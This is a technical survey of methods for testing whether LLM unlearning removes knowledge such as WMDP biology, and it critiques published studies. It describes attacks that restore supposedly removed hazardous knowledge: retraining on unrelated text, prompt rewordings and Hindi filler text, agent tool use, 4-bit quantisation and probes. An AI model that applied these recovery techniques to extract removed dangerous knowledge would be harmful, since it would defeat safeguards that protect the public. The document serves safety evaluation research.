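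The RMU, NPO and refusal-trained models all scored 28–30% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 64% for the original model. After retraining on ten examples from the retain set, the RMU model scored 62%, the NPO model 53% and the refusal-trained model 57%, and MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. Retraining on a larger sample from the retain set restored all three to the original model's score. On this test, unlearning had no consistent advantage over ordinary refusal training.

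Łucki and colleagues call these ten examples "unrelated", but the retain set includes general biology, so the examples may have been related to the forgotten topic without containing its facts. Whether they were related can affect the result. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that in models unlearned by redirecting their activations, as RMU does, a few examples from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while unrelated examples did not restore it.

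The same work found that retraining on text about one WMDP subject, biology or cybersecurity, brought back knowledge of the other. Text about biological viruses can't teach a model the answers to questions about computer networks, so the result suggests that one mechanism was hiding both subjects and that retraining on either one weakened it.

Similar sentence structure may matter as well as a similar topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that harmless retraining tends to bring forgotten content back, and attributes this largely to syntax. If so, a sentence about the roof of Haldwick's town hall might help restore the fact about Orrenby's because the two sentences have a similar structure. A tester who retrained the model only on encyclopedia prose could then miss facts that question-and-answer text would bring back.

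Retraining on unrelated text can also restore lost accuracy. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher took six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that others had unlearned on WMDP biology and retrained them on GSM8K, a collection of math problems. The original model had scored 73.2% on the biology questions. The fourth column below gives the share of the lost accuracy that returned.

| Method | Biology before | Biology after | Loss regained | MMLU before | MMLU after |
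|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Gradient Difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

The RMU result is the clearest. After retraining on mathematics problems, which contain almost no dangerous biology, the model's biology score rose by 41 points while its general knowledge score fell slightly. This is hard to explain unless the biology was already in the weights. The contrast with *Beyond Forgetting* also means that one failed attempt to recover knowledge with unrelated text is poor evidence of removal, since a different text or a longer run might have succeeded.

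Retraining on the forget set itself is the hardest test to pass and the hardest to interpret. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, whose method BLADE had the leading scores on several TOFU tasks, acknowledge that its performance degrades when the model is fine-tuned on the original forget data. They think this happens because training stops at weights that only just remove the traces of the data. That may be right, but any model can learn facts from text that contains them, so the drop alone doesn't show that the facts were still in the model before retraining.

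BLADE's design gives a stronger reason for doubt. The method leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition made from two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where α/r is a scaling factor. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count it as a practical advantage that switching off the addition gives back the original model. While the two parts remain separate, then, all the knowledge is still in W₀ by design. This is convenient for a company that may want to reverse the unlearning, but a company that published the model in this form would be publishing the knowledge too.

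### New learning, repaired models and lucky answers

The main objection to relearning tests is that accuracy can rise for reasons other than the return of stored knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using TOFU's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author, and trained the model Phi-1.5 on some of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have stored any knowledge of these authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still improved significantly.

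Facts about different invented people should be independent, so the questions must contain some pattern that helps a model choose the right option. Perhaps the correct answers share a style that the wrong ones lack. A test based on these questions could therefore give the false impression that a method had hidden knowledge, when the retraining had supplied it. This is much less of a problem for the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study, where the random years leave little pattern to learn and the control stayed near chance. It is also little of a problem when cybersecurity knowledge returns after retraining on biology.

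Feng and colleagues also found that the result depends on how the experimenter scores the answers. After retraining, unlearned models recovered nearly all of their accuracy on WMDP biology when scored by the letter they chose, but recovered less when scored by the probability of the answer's text, particularly the NPO models. Shone and Dunlap found the opposite discrepancy, with text scores revealing knowledge that letter scores had missed. An experimenter who reports only one kind of score may therefore be measuring the ability to use the letters more than knowledge of the subject.

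Retraining can also repair general damage. The Gradient Difference model in the table above scored 24.9% on MMLU before retraining, no better than guessing, and 54.7% afterwards. Its biology score may have risen only because it could answer questions again. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a Zephyr model ruined by gradient ascent regained 17 points on the forget questions while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%.

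The method may still have hidden knowledge. If a repaired model can answer held-out questions about facts that were not in the retraining data, those facts survived the damage. But the damage may have made them inaccessible along with everything else, in which case the method did not hide them selectively. A model that stays ruined after retraining is not good evidence of removal either. Two of the Zephyr models in the TRIAGE evaluation stayed ruined, so we can infer little from their low scores about what their weights contained. A relearning test therefore needs a retain score before and after retraining.

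A model can also pick the correct letter by guessing. The researcher who retrained the six models on mathematics also read some of their written answers. Most of these came from a related experiment, which restored correct answers in the RMU and ILU-RMU models by removing an internal direction instead of retraining. The reasoning supported the choice in 40% of the newly correct RMU answers and 47% of the ILU-RMU ones. In the rest, it contradicted the choice or failed to support it. The pattern was similar in a smaller check after retraining, although the researcher knew which intervention each answer came from.

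For comparison, among questions that the unlearned models had answered correctly both before and after the intervention, the reasoning was sound in only 60–63% of cases, so the models were evidently poor at explaining themselves even when they were right. Guessing would also explain some of the unsound reasoning. The RMU model scored about 54% after the intervention, so by the guessing formula a little over a quarter of its correct answers were luck. Recovered accuracy probably exaggerates how much usable knowledge returned, but much of it was real. The problem is worse for the two NPO models, which wrote incoherent text. The researcher did not count NPO-ILU's 17-point rise as recovery at all.

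Another objection is that the test may be too strict. A reader of Roger's summary imagined removing everything about Harry Potter from a model with perfect precision. This might leave a hole of exactly the right shape, so that a little retraining on some of the facts would restore the rest. The reply was that an attacker could use such a hole too. Deeb and Roger's definition leads to the same conclusion, because if the shape of the hole depends on the facts closely enough to restore them, the weights still contain information about those facts. The objection is more serious when facts support one another, as in a novel, because a model might then infer a missing fact from the ones it has just learned.

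### Methods that claim to withstand retraining

Several methods, including Sondej and Yang's CIR, aim to make forgotten knowledge harder to recover. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces another, DareU. The paper tests recovery by fine-tuning unlearned Llama 2 models on the TOFU forget set and measuring how fast their answers come to resemble the true ones. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training recovered rapidly. Those unlearned with DareU recovered more slowly but did not match a model retrained without the forget set.

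That comparison helps account for new learning, because the retrained model also has to learn the facts from the text. The gap between the two suggests that DareU left some of the knowledge in the model. But the curves measure each model's gain from its own starting point, so they don't show the level it reached. If one method had made a model's answers far worse than those of a model that never learned the facts, it would have more room to improve, which would partly explain a fast gain.

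Siddiqui et al. (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found two properties that predict an unlearned model's resistance to relearning. One is the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. The other is whether the models on the line between them also perform well, which indicates that unlearning has not moved the model far in any important sense. They used this finding to design new methods and report the best resistance to relearning so far. The idea is plausible, since a small change should be easier to reverse than a large one. However, distance alone can't prove removal, because a developer could move the weights a long way without removing the facts.

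Two defences that were claimed to resist retraining have worked against some kinds of retraining and failed against others. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning will not restore them. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model supplied by the method's inventors, trying a wide range of learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. They recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also note that TAR, which trains a model to resist simulated retraining, is vulnerable to fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights.

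### Reporting a relearning result

A single accuracy after retraining omits most of what a reader needs. Suppose an experimenter has 500 independent facts about Orrenby, retrains on 400 and tests on the other 100 with four-option questions. Method A hides the facts, and method B removes most of them. With invented numbers, held-out accuracy might be:

| Training steps | Original model | Method A | Method B |
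|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 26% | 31% |
| 20 | 91% | 58% | 33% |
| 100 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| 500 | 91% | 80% | 37% |

Before retraining, method A looks better. After 500 steps, its recovery rate as Deeb and Roger define it is 80/91, or 88%, and method B's is 41%. Subtracting the 25% that a guesser would get gives a more informative figure:

recovery fraction = (unlearned model after retraining − chance) / (original model after retraining − chance)

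The recovery fraction is 83% for method A and 18% for method B. If a model that never learned the facts also scores above 25% after the retraining, its score should replace the 25% chance level in the formula. With only 100 questions, method B's accuracy of 37% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so its recovery fraction could be from about 4% to 33%. The experimenter can conclude that B removed much more than A, but not that it removed nearly everything.

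It is also fairer to compare methods by the fraction of lost accuracy that retraining restores than by the number of points. The TRIAGE evaluation found on several models that retraining restored the most points for the methods that had looked best beforehand. Ranking methods by their score before retraining can therefore mislead, but part of this pattern is arithmetic, since retraining can restore only three points if the method lowered accuracy by only three.

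The curve over training steps matters because recovery can start late, as it did with EvoMU's model. Stopping the test at 500 steps would have made that model look strongly resistant to retraining. The curve for method A rises steeply within 20 steps, which suggests that retraining restored access to knowledge the model still had. A slow, steady rise would look more like ordinary learning.

The experimenter should try several learning rates and report the results for all of them, because a rate that is too low leaves the hiding mechanism in place and one that is too high damages the model. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and used the highest value. Picking the highest of many noisy figures biases the result upward, and each of these figures had a margin of error of about 5.5 points because it came from two runs of 157 questions.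 The bias is far too small to explain a return from near chance to almost the original accuracy, but it could account for a rise of a few points. Choosing the settings on one group of held-out facts and reporting accuracy on another would remove it.

When retraining recovers none of the removed knowledge, the most important thing to report is the largest budget the experimenter tried, including the amount of text, the number of steps and the kinds of fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues recommend also declaring a limit on how much new information the test may put into the model. For method B, an honest report would give a recovery fraction of 18% after 500 steps on 400 facts and name the learning rates and types of text used. Someone with a larger budget could continue from there.

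## Testing removal with new prompts, compression and internal measurements

A relearning test requires access to the model's weights, a supply of independent facts and repeated training runs. Experimenters can often learn something with less effort by rewording the questions, running the model as an agent, rounding its weights to fewer bits or measuring its activations. If one of these tests recovers a fact that the model could neither guess nor look up, the unlearning did not remove it. If none does, the fact may still be in the weights, because each test detects only some ways of hiding knowledge.

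### New prompts

Prompt tests work even on a hosted model, because the tester only has to send text and read the replies. In November 2026, Microsoft Research publicised a prompt-testing experiment that its staff had run with students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

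Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a small Llama model about all of TOFU's invented authors and then made it unlearn two of them. They compared NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. A second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles, including role-play and appeals to authority, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attempt.

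With RMU, 270 of the 320 replies passed this mark, which gives the 84.3%. The other three methods scored between 72.8% and 75.3%, and the model before unlearning scored 87.5%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that unlearning achieved very little.

Gupta and colleagues did not run the attack on a model that had never learned about the authors, so nobody knows how much of the 84.3% such a model would have scored. It could be a lot, because the judge sometimes gave credit for wrong answers. When one model invented an architect father and a journalist mother for an author whose parents were a florist and a game developer, the judge gave it 0.739. A human annotator checked ten replies and agreed with the judge on five of the seven it had counted as leaks.

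Retrying makes these errors more serious. If a judge wrongly counted 20% of uninformed replies as leaks, and each question got five independent attempts, a model with none of the knowledge would seem to leak 67% of the answers. Some of the answers are also easy to guess, including the paper's main example of a recovered fact, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

Other replies are much harder to explain by guessing. An NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, and an AltPO model named the right literary prize. These models clearly still contained some of the facts. The evidence is weakest for RMU, the source of the headline figure. The annotator read three RMU replies. Two revealed nothing, and the third was a partial leak, but much of what it repeated was already in the question.

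It is also unclear how much the elaborate prompting mattered, because prompts that only asked for the full factual answer succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, close to the rates for role-play. The paper contrasts its results with SimNPO's near-perfect Forget Quality of 0.999, but that number is the p-value from TOFU's test comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. With only 40 questions, the test could easily miss a difference.

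Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages. They scored the replies by word overlap with the true answer instead of using the judge, and only 33 of 1,116 counted as leaks, none of them in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with them, so the low rate may be due more to the measure than to the models.

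#### Why RMU can pass

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, which can be scored without a judge. They turned the questions into a conversation or a poem, translated them, removed technical terms, or put irrelevant filler text before them. The original Zephyr model got 66.5% right, and versions unlearned with RMU and with a method called ELM got about 30%.

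Putting Hindi filler text before the questions raised the ELM model's accuracy substantially, to 57.3%. After correction for guessing, that is 78% of the original model's score. Irrelevant filler can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is stronger evidence than anything in the Microsoft study, but none of the other seven methods showed a comparable rise.

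Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU and TAR removed the knowledge robustly. The TAR model had also lost general ability, so part of its resistance may just come from that damage. The RMU model kept its general ability, but the conclusion about RMU conflicts with the retraining results, in which training on mathematics restored most of an RMU model's lost biology knowledge.

A model treated with RMU can pass a prompt test and still keep the knowledge because the detector that triggers the scrambling responds to the topic, which most rewordings leave unchanged. Rewriting a question about a virus as a poem, for example, doesn't change its topic. To extract a fact, a prompt has to lead to it without triggering the detector, as the questions that didn't name the disaster did in the Challenger experiment. Jang and colleagues tried something similar by replacing technical terms with variables,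 but RMU's score did not change significantly, perhaps because the rest of the question and the answer options still revealed the topic.

In this study, only 40% of replies from the model unlearned with RMU were a plain letter from A to D, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored every other reply as 25% correct, the rate expected from guessing, which brings RMU's total to about 31%. To check whether bad formatting was masking correct answers, they compared the probabilities the model gave the four letters, and found about the same accuracy. But both measures depend on the letters, and in models whose letter scores were near chance, Shone and Dunlap found correct answers by scoring the answer text instead.

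One of the two studies ranks RMU as the leakiest of four methods, while the other ranks it among the most robust of eight. The studies tested different facts and scored them differently. The strength of the unlearning also differed, since RMU had the lowest Forget Quality in the Microsoft study before any attack. A ranking from one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another. Shankar and colleagues add that TOFU, RWKU, WMDP and MUSE all fix their prompts in advance, but an attacker who knew which method a developer had used could design prompts to defeat it.

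#### Answers that the model did not store

A model can also work out an answer from related facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that such facts can greatly weaken unlearning even when the target fact seems to be gone, and even when the model holds the related facts with low confidence. If a model has lost the fact that Orrenby's town hall has a slate roof but remembers that every public building in the town does, it will still answer correctly. This is a failure for a developer worried about a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show that the original fact is still in the weights.

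A soft-token attack is a more powerful kind of prompt. An optimiser adjusts lists of numbers, which go into the model in place of words, until the model produces the right answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these attacks an inadequate tool for auditing unlearning. The optimiser needs the right answer as its target, so it can encode the answer in the input instead of drawing it out of the weights.

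### Running the model as an agent

An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as a search engine or a database. Its reasoning and tool exchanges can reveal a fact that the final answer leaves out. The tools can also supply facts that the model never learned, so an experimenter has to check both whether a fact appeared and where it came from.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer, and treated 1,000 of them as the forget set. Each experiment stored the personal details in only one place: the model's weights, its prompt, a collection of texts or a database. They then read the agent's reasoning, what it sent to its tools, what the tools returned, the passages it retrieved, its final answer and a summary they asked for afterwards. They counted a query as a leak if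 the detail appeared in any of these six outputs.

Checking the extra outputs can make a large difference. When a Llama model had the details in its weights and had undergone no unlearning, its final answer revealed them on 15% of queries, while either the answer or the summary revealed them on 68%. Part of this gap arose because the agent failed to finish in the required format on 45% of queries, often leaving no final answer to read. The summary also came from a separate prompt, so the result resembles a prompt test in which a second way of asking brings out a fact that the first did not.

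#### Leaks and lookups

When the details were in the database, the Llama agent revealed them on 86% of queries, although its weights contained none of them. TOFU and MUSE would report no leakage, which Yu and colleagues treat as a blind spot. It is a blind spot for a person who has asked a company to delete their address, since the agent still gives the address out. But as tests of the weights, TOFU and MUSE give the correct result, because the weights contain nothing to unlearn. The company has to delete the database entry instead.

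Filtering the agent's output doesn't solve the problem either. StaR, which removes protected details from the agent's reasoning, reduced the share of final answers that revealed a protected detail from 83% to 46%. The details still appeared in the database's replies on 86% of queries, so anyone who could read the agent's full record would have found as many of them as before.

Tools can also undo the practical benefit of unlearning. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the unlearning method NPO to a model that knew the Harry Potter books. Its score on questions about the books fell from 37.9 to 9.7, then rose to 29.8 when it could use tools such as web search. On RWKU's questions about famous people, the score fell from 57.7 to 44.6, then rose to 68.6 with tools, higher than the original model's score without them.

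These increases are poor evidence of hidden knowledge. The original model's RWKU score also rose with tools, from 57.7 to 74.6, and a model never trained on facts about the people could presumably have looked them up too. To test the weights, an experimenter should switch the tools off or use invented facts that no tool can find. If the tools have to stay on, the experimenter should give the same tools to a model that never had the knowledge and compare the results.

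Chen and colleagues propose training the agent not to look up the forgotten subject. Their method gives the highest reward for a safe refusal or an uninformative reply and the lowest for revealing the answer. With tools available, the NPO model's RWKU score fell from 68.6 to 47.5 after this training. The method is designed to suppress knowledge, which may suit a developer who cares only about the agent's replies.

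#### Twenty methods on three models

The main comparison in K-Bench puts the details back in the weights, where unlearning is supposed to work. Yu and colleagues ran 20 published methods on a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model, and scored each result by

K = (1 − forget leakage) · (1 − |change in retain leakage|) · (1 − added failures)

where a failure is a query on which the agent does not finish properly. They conclude that none of the 20 methods demonstrably removed the details. In 32 of the 60 combinations, the agent failed on at least half of the queries in the forget or retain set, and they gave no score at all.

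Half of those 32 cases involved the Llama model, whose agent had already failed on nearly half of the queries before unlearning, so they are weak evidence about the methods. FLAT was the best method for Llama, RMU for Mistral and LoKU for Qwen. FLAT made the agent collapse on Mistral and Qwen. Most methods ran with shared settings, and Yüce and colleagues found on TOFU that tuning each method separately can change the ranking considerably.

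A smaller experiment is more informative about removal because it includes a reference model trained only on the people in the retain set. In the Llama results below, "recall" is the share of the true detail that the model gives when asked directly, and "forced choice" is how often it ranks the true detail first among four options.

| Model | Recall | Forced choice | Agent leakage | Agent failures |
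|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78% | 100% | 77% | 46% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 59% | 0% | 100% |
| Gradient Difference | 3% | 61% | 0% | 94% |
| NPO | 52% | 95% | 39% | 31% |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 57% | 95% | 7% | 98% |
| Reference, never had the details | 3% | 11% | 7% | 63% |

The model trained to say "I don't know" leaked as little as the reference when it ran as an agent, but only because the agent no longer worked. In a forced choice, it still picked the right detail 95% of the time. The model trained with gradient ascent was so damaged that it recalled nothing, yet it also chose the right option far more often than the reference did. The forced choice takes much less computing than running an agent, and here it revealed knowledge that the agent test had missed.

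The reference model's 11% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. A Llama model with no training on any of these people scored 24%, so training on the retain set must have lowered the score. The wrong options may have been details of people in the retain set, which training had made more likely as answers. A score below chance is not always a sign of hidden knowledge, and a reference model's score is a better standard than 25% when one exists.

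Agents can also stop leaking for reasons other than forgetting. Yu and colleagues tried methods that edit the model's activations while it runs, and some reduced leakage almost to zero. But in 97% of the collapsed runs, the agent planned the right lookup and then entered a placeholder instead of the person's name, so the database found no match and the detail never appeared.

K-Bench penalises such breakdowns, but its score does not distinguish removal from hiding. ECO scored 0.91 on Mistral and 0.92 on Qwen, higher than any of the 20 methods. It detects the names of protected people and replaces them with noise before the text reaches the model, leaving the weights unchanged. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, defining their goal as resistance to extraction and not claiming that the secret is gone. On Llama, FLAT scored 0.76, while the reference model scored only 0.67 because the reference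 agent failed so often. An automated search that used this score would choose a good filter over actual removal of the knowledge.

### Rounding the weights

People who run open models often compress them first by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values. Using 4 bits per weight allows 16 values, and using 8 bits allows 256.

Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning often changes each weight very little. Suppose the weights in one part of a model lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Sixteen evenly spaced values are then about 0.013 apart. If unlearning moved a weight by 0.0001, the old weight and the new one will nearly always round to the same value. When the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, the chance that they round differently is

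|δ| / s

where δ is the change and s is the spacing. In this example the chance is 0.75% with 4 bits and about 13% with 8 bits. At 4 bits, more than 99% of the weights end up exactly where they would have been if nobody had unlearned anything.

The few weights that round differently move by a whole step, far more than unlearning moved them. On average, these jumps make up for the changes that rounding erased. But rounding has turned a small, coordinated adjustment across many weights into a few large, scattered jumps, and the adjustment's effect can disappear in the noise that rounding adds. How much knowledge returns depends on the size and pattern of the changes, and an experimenter has to measure it.

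In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that include a term to protect retained knowledge. The unlearned models showed on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before rounding, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, as the calculation above suggests. Developers who want to protect the retain score tend to make small changes to the weights, which are the easiest for rounding to erase.

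Compression is a faster test than retraining and takes only minutes. It also involves no new text, so a large rise in accuracy can't come from new learning. Experimenters should compress the original model in the same way for comparison, because rounding also damages knowledge that nobody tried to remove.

The test misses knowledge hidden by large weight changes. A few neurons with heavily altered weights would probably still scramble or block answers after rounding. A developer could also pass the test by training with bigger steps, without removing any more knowledge. The test is still worth running on an open model, because many users will compress the model for their own reasons and may accidentally restore the knowledge.

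### Measuring what is inside

The last group of tests examines the model's internal activity or its probabilities. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read a piece of information from the activations. For a statement such as "Orrenby's town hall has a slate roof", the experimenter records the activations h at one layer and computes

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b on statements that the experimenter knows to be true or false, and leaves the model itself alone. The experimenter then tests the probe on other statements. Each one takes a single pass through the model, so probing every layer is affordable.

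A model like Zephyr-7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, enough for a linear probe to sort a few hundred training statements into nearly any two groups, even random ones. High accuracy on those statements is therefore no evidence that the model kept the knowledge. Accuracy on new statements is better evidence, but the probe may be detecting a style that true statements share and false ones lack. Training a probe in the same way on a model that never had the knowledge would show how much the style contributes.

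Even a probe that passes these checks doesn't prove that the model can use the knowledge. The probe shows that the activations carry some trace of the answer, but later layers may ignore or cancel it. If neurons near the output block "slate", a probe in the middle layers could read the right answer while the model never gives it. That would be good evidence that the unlearning hid the fact, but not that anyone could get it out with a prompt.

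The opposite mistake, in which a probe misses knowledge the model still has, is more dangerous. Jang and colleagues trained probes on every layer of the Zephyr models and found no meaningful information about the answers in the RMU model, as Li and colleagues had reported earlier. In the ELM model, Hindi filler text raised the accuracy of both the probes and the written answers.

Either removal or scrambling could produce RMU's result. A fact in the weights appears in the activations only when the model retrieves it, so if scrambling prevents retrieval, a probe can't detect the fact. Probes, like prompts, can therefore miss knowledge that is still in the weights. Retraining the model or restoring particular neurons, as Shone and Dunlap did, avoids this problem.

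In K-Bench, Yu and colleagues used a method called LEACE to try to erase the direction in the activations that separates people in the forget set from other people. To check that such a direction existed, they compared the real labels with randomly shuffled ones. The real labels gave a significantly stronger signal in 18 of 27 fits, but the signal was so far below the method's threshold that LEACE removed nothing, and the agent behaved as before.

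Another useful measurement is the probability that a model gives to the forgotten text. K-Bench includes a membership inference test, which reports roughly how often the model gives a forgotten text a higher probability than one it wasn't trained on. A model that knows neither text should score about 50%. After unlearning with NPO, Mistral scored 21%, compared with 54% for the reference, so it usually gave the forgotten texts lower probabilities than texts it had never been trained on. It also chose the right option in 40% of forced choices, compared with 14% for the reference. An experimenter who had measured only recall would have concluded that the details were gone, because the model recalled only 4% of them, about the same as the reference.

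### Which test catches which kind of hiding

In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort twelve unlearning methods into three families: those that push the model's output away from the forgotten text, those that disturb its internal representations, and those that teach it to reject questions. When these methods hide knowledge instead of removing it, the families correspond roughly to blocking, scrambling and refusal, respectively.

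One clear recovery is enough to show that knowledge remained. Several failed attempts to recover it are weaker evidence of removal when the tests share a weakness. For example, RMU's scrambling stops the answer from forming, and that alone can let a model pass tests with reworded questions, letter scoring and linear probes. The entries below combine the results above with inferences from each mechanism, and a particular model may behave differently.

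| Test | Cost | Scrambling (RMU) | Blocking (NPO, gradient ascent) | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Many replies, often a judge; no access to weights | Only if the prompt avoids the detector | Sometimes | Often |
| Forced choice | One pass per option; needs probabilities | Letters usually miss it; answer text may catch it | Often | Usually |
| Reading all of an agent's outputs | Several steps per query | Unlikely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
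| Rounding to 4 bits | Minutes; needs weights | Only if the changes are small | If the changes are small | If the changes are small |
| Linear probe | One pass per statement; needs activations | Misses it if scrambling comes before retrieval | Often | Often |
| Retraining on some of the facts | Repeated training runs; needs weights | Usually | Usually | Usually |

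## Checking the tests on models known to have or lack the knowledge

A test for knowledge removal can wrongly pass a model that hides the knowledge or wrongly reject one that has lost it. To find out how often each error happens, an experimenter has to run the test on models already known to hide the knowledge or to lack it.

Models that have the knowledge are easy to obtain, but models that lack it are easy to obtain only for invented facts, which the experimenter can leave out of the fine-tuning, as TOFU does. For knowledge from original training, someone has to train a model without it, build a model designed so that the knowledge can be removed, or copy a model's behaviour into a fresh network.

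### Training on filtered text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dual-use biology out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and they kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training text. Their strictest filter discarded all the others. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the others during the last stage of training, and restored nearly half of those. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

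O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best existing methods applied after training. They acknowledge that this is still not much in absolute terms, since a run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good training text to be harder for an attacker to get than computing time.

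Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text separated the models more clearly. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but models protected by circuit breaking, which redirects activations on harmful text much as RMU does, quickly regained the knowledge. The test was therefore correct for both kinds of model.

The filtered models also help find faults in a test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Suppose the original model scores 65% and an unlearned one scores 25%. If retraining taught the unlearned model only to choose the longest option, the model would seem to have recovered just over half of what it lost. To reduce this problem, O'Brien and colleagues used a subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

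O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology documents with deliberate errors, hoping that false beliefs would make the truth harder to learn. Training the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores on the biology tests instead. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to exploit patterns in the questions. The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an unlearning test that supplies such a passage would fail even a model that never had the knowledge.

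These models are imperfect references. A keyword filter misses some relevant text, so the filtered model doesn't lack the knowledge completely. O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, which leaves a fairly small gap between its score and guessing. But they released both versions, so other researchers can apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one.

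### Building in a part that can be deleted

A developer can instead train one model on everything, confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of it, and delete that part afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the basic technique of controlling which weights each piece of training text can change. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserved a few neurons and one attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) in each layer for the subject to be removed. Text labelled as part of that subject could change only the reserved weights. During training on some of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

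They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They then retrained it and three other models on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
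| SGTM, reserved weights deleted | 350 | 92 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million |

The two filtered models show how long retraining takes when a model starts with little or no knowledge of biology. The SGTM model took just as long, but the RMU model took about a seventh of the time, so it must have kept a great deal of its biology knowledge.

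SGTM was slightly worse than the filtered models at predicting general text, which may explain part of its resistance, since a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general performance, its curve eventually merged with that of the model trained without biology articles. The reference model should therefore have about the same general ability as the candidate.

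Unlike a filter, the method also tolerates labelling mistakes. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million tokens of the Spanish left unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Little Spanish leaked into the rest of the model because unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes the reserved weights too, once they specialise in Spanish. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, but all of these models were tiny. Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text instead of testing them on WMDP, because even the Wikipedia model was too small to give meaningful results on it.

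#### GRAM

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe GRAM, a method that adds small removable modules to every layer of a model, one for each subject. They used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject's modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

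The knowledge score is the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. On children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic it kept and 0.61 on one it had removed. A model that had never seen the removed topic still scored 0.65, because training on other stories can teach a model most of what it needs to predict stories about that topic.

In models with 800 million weights trained on web text, code and scientific papers, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject and resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. Retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. GRAM stayed close to filtering at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes.

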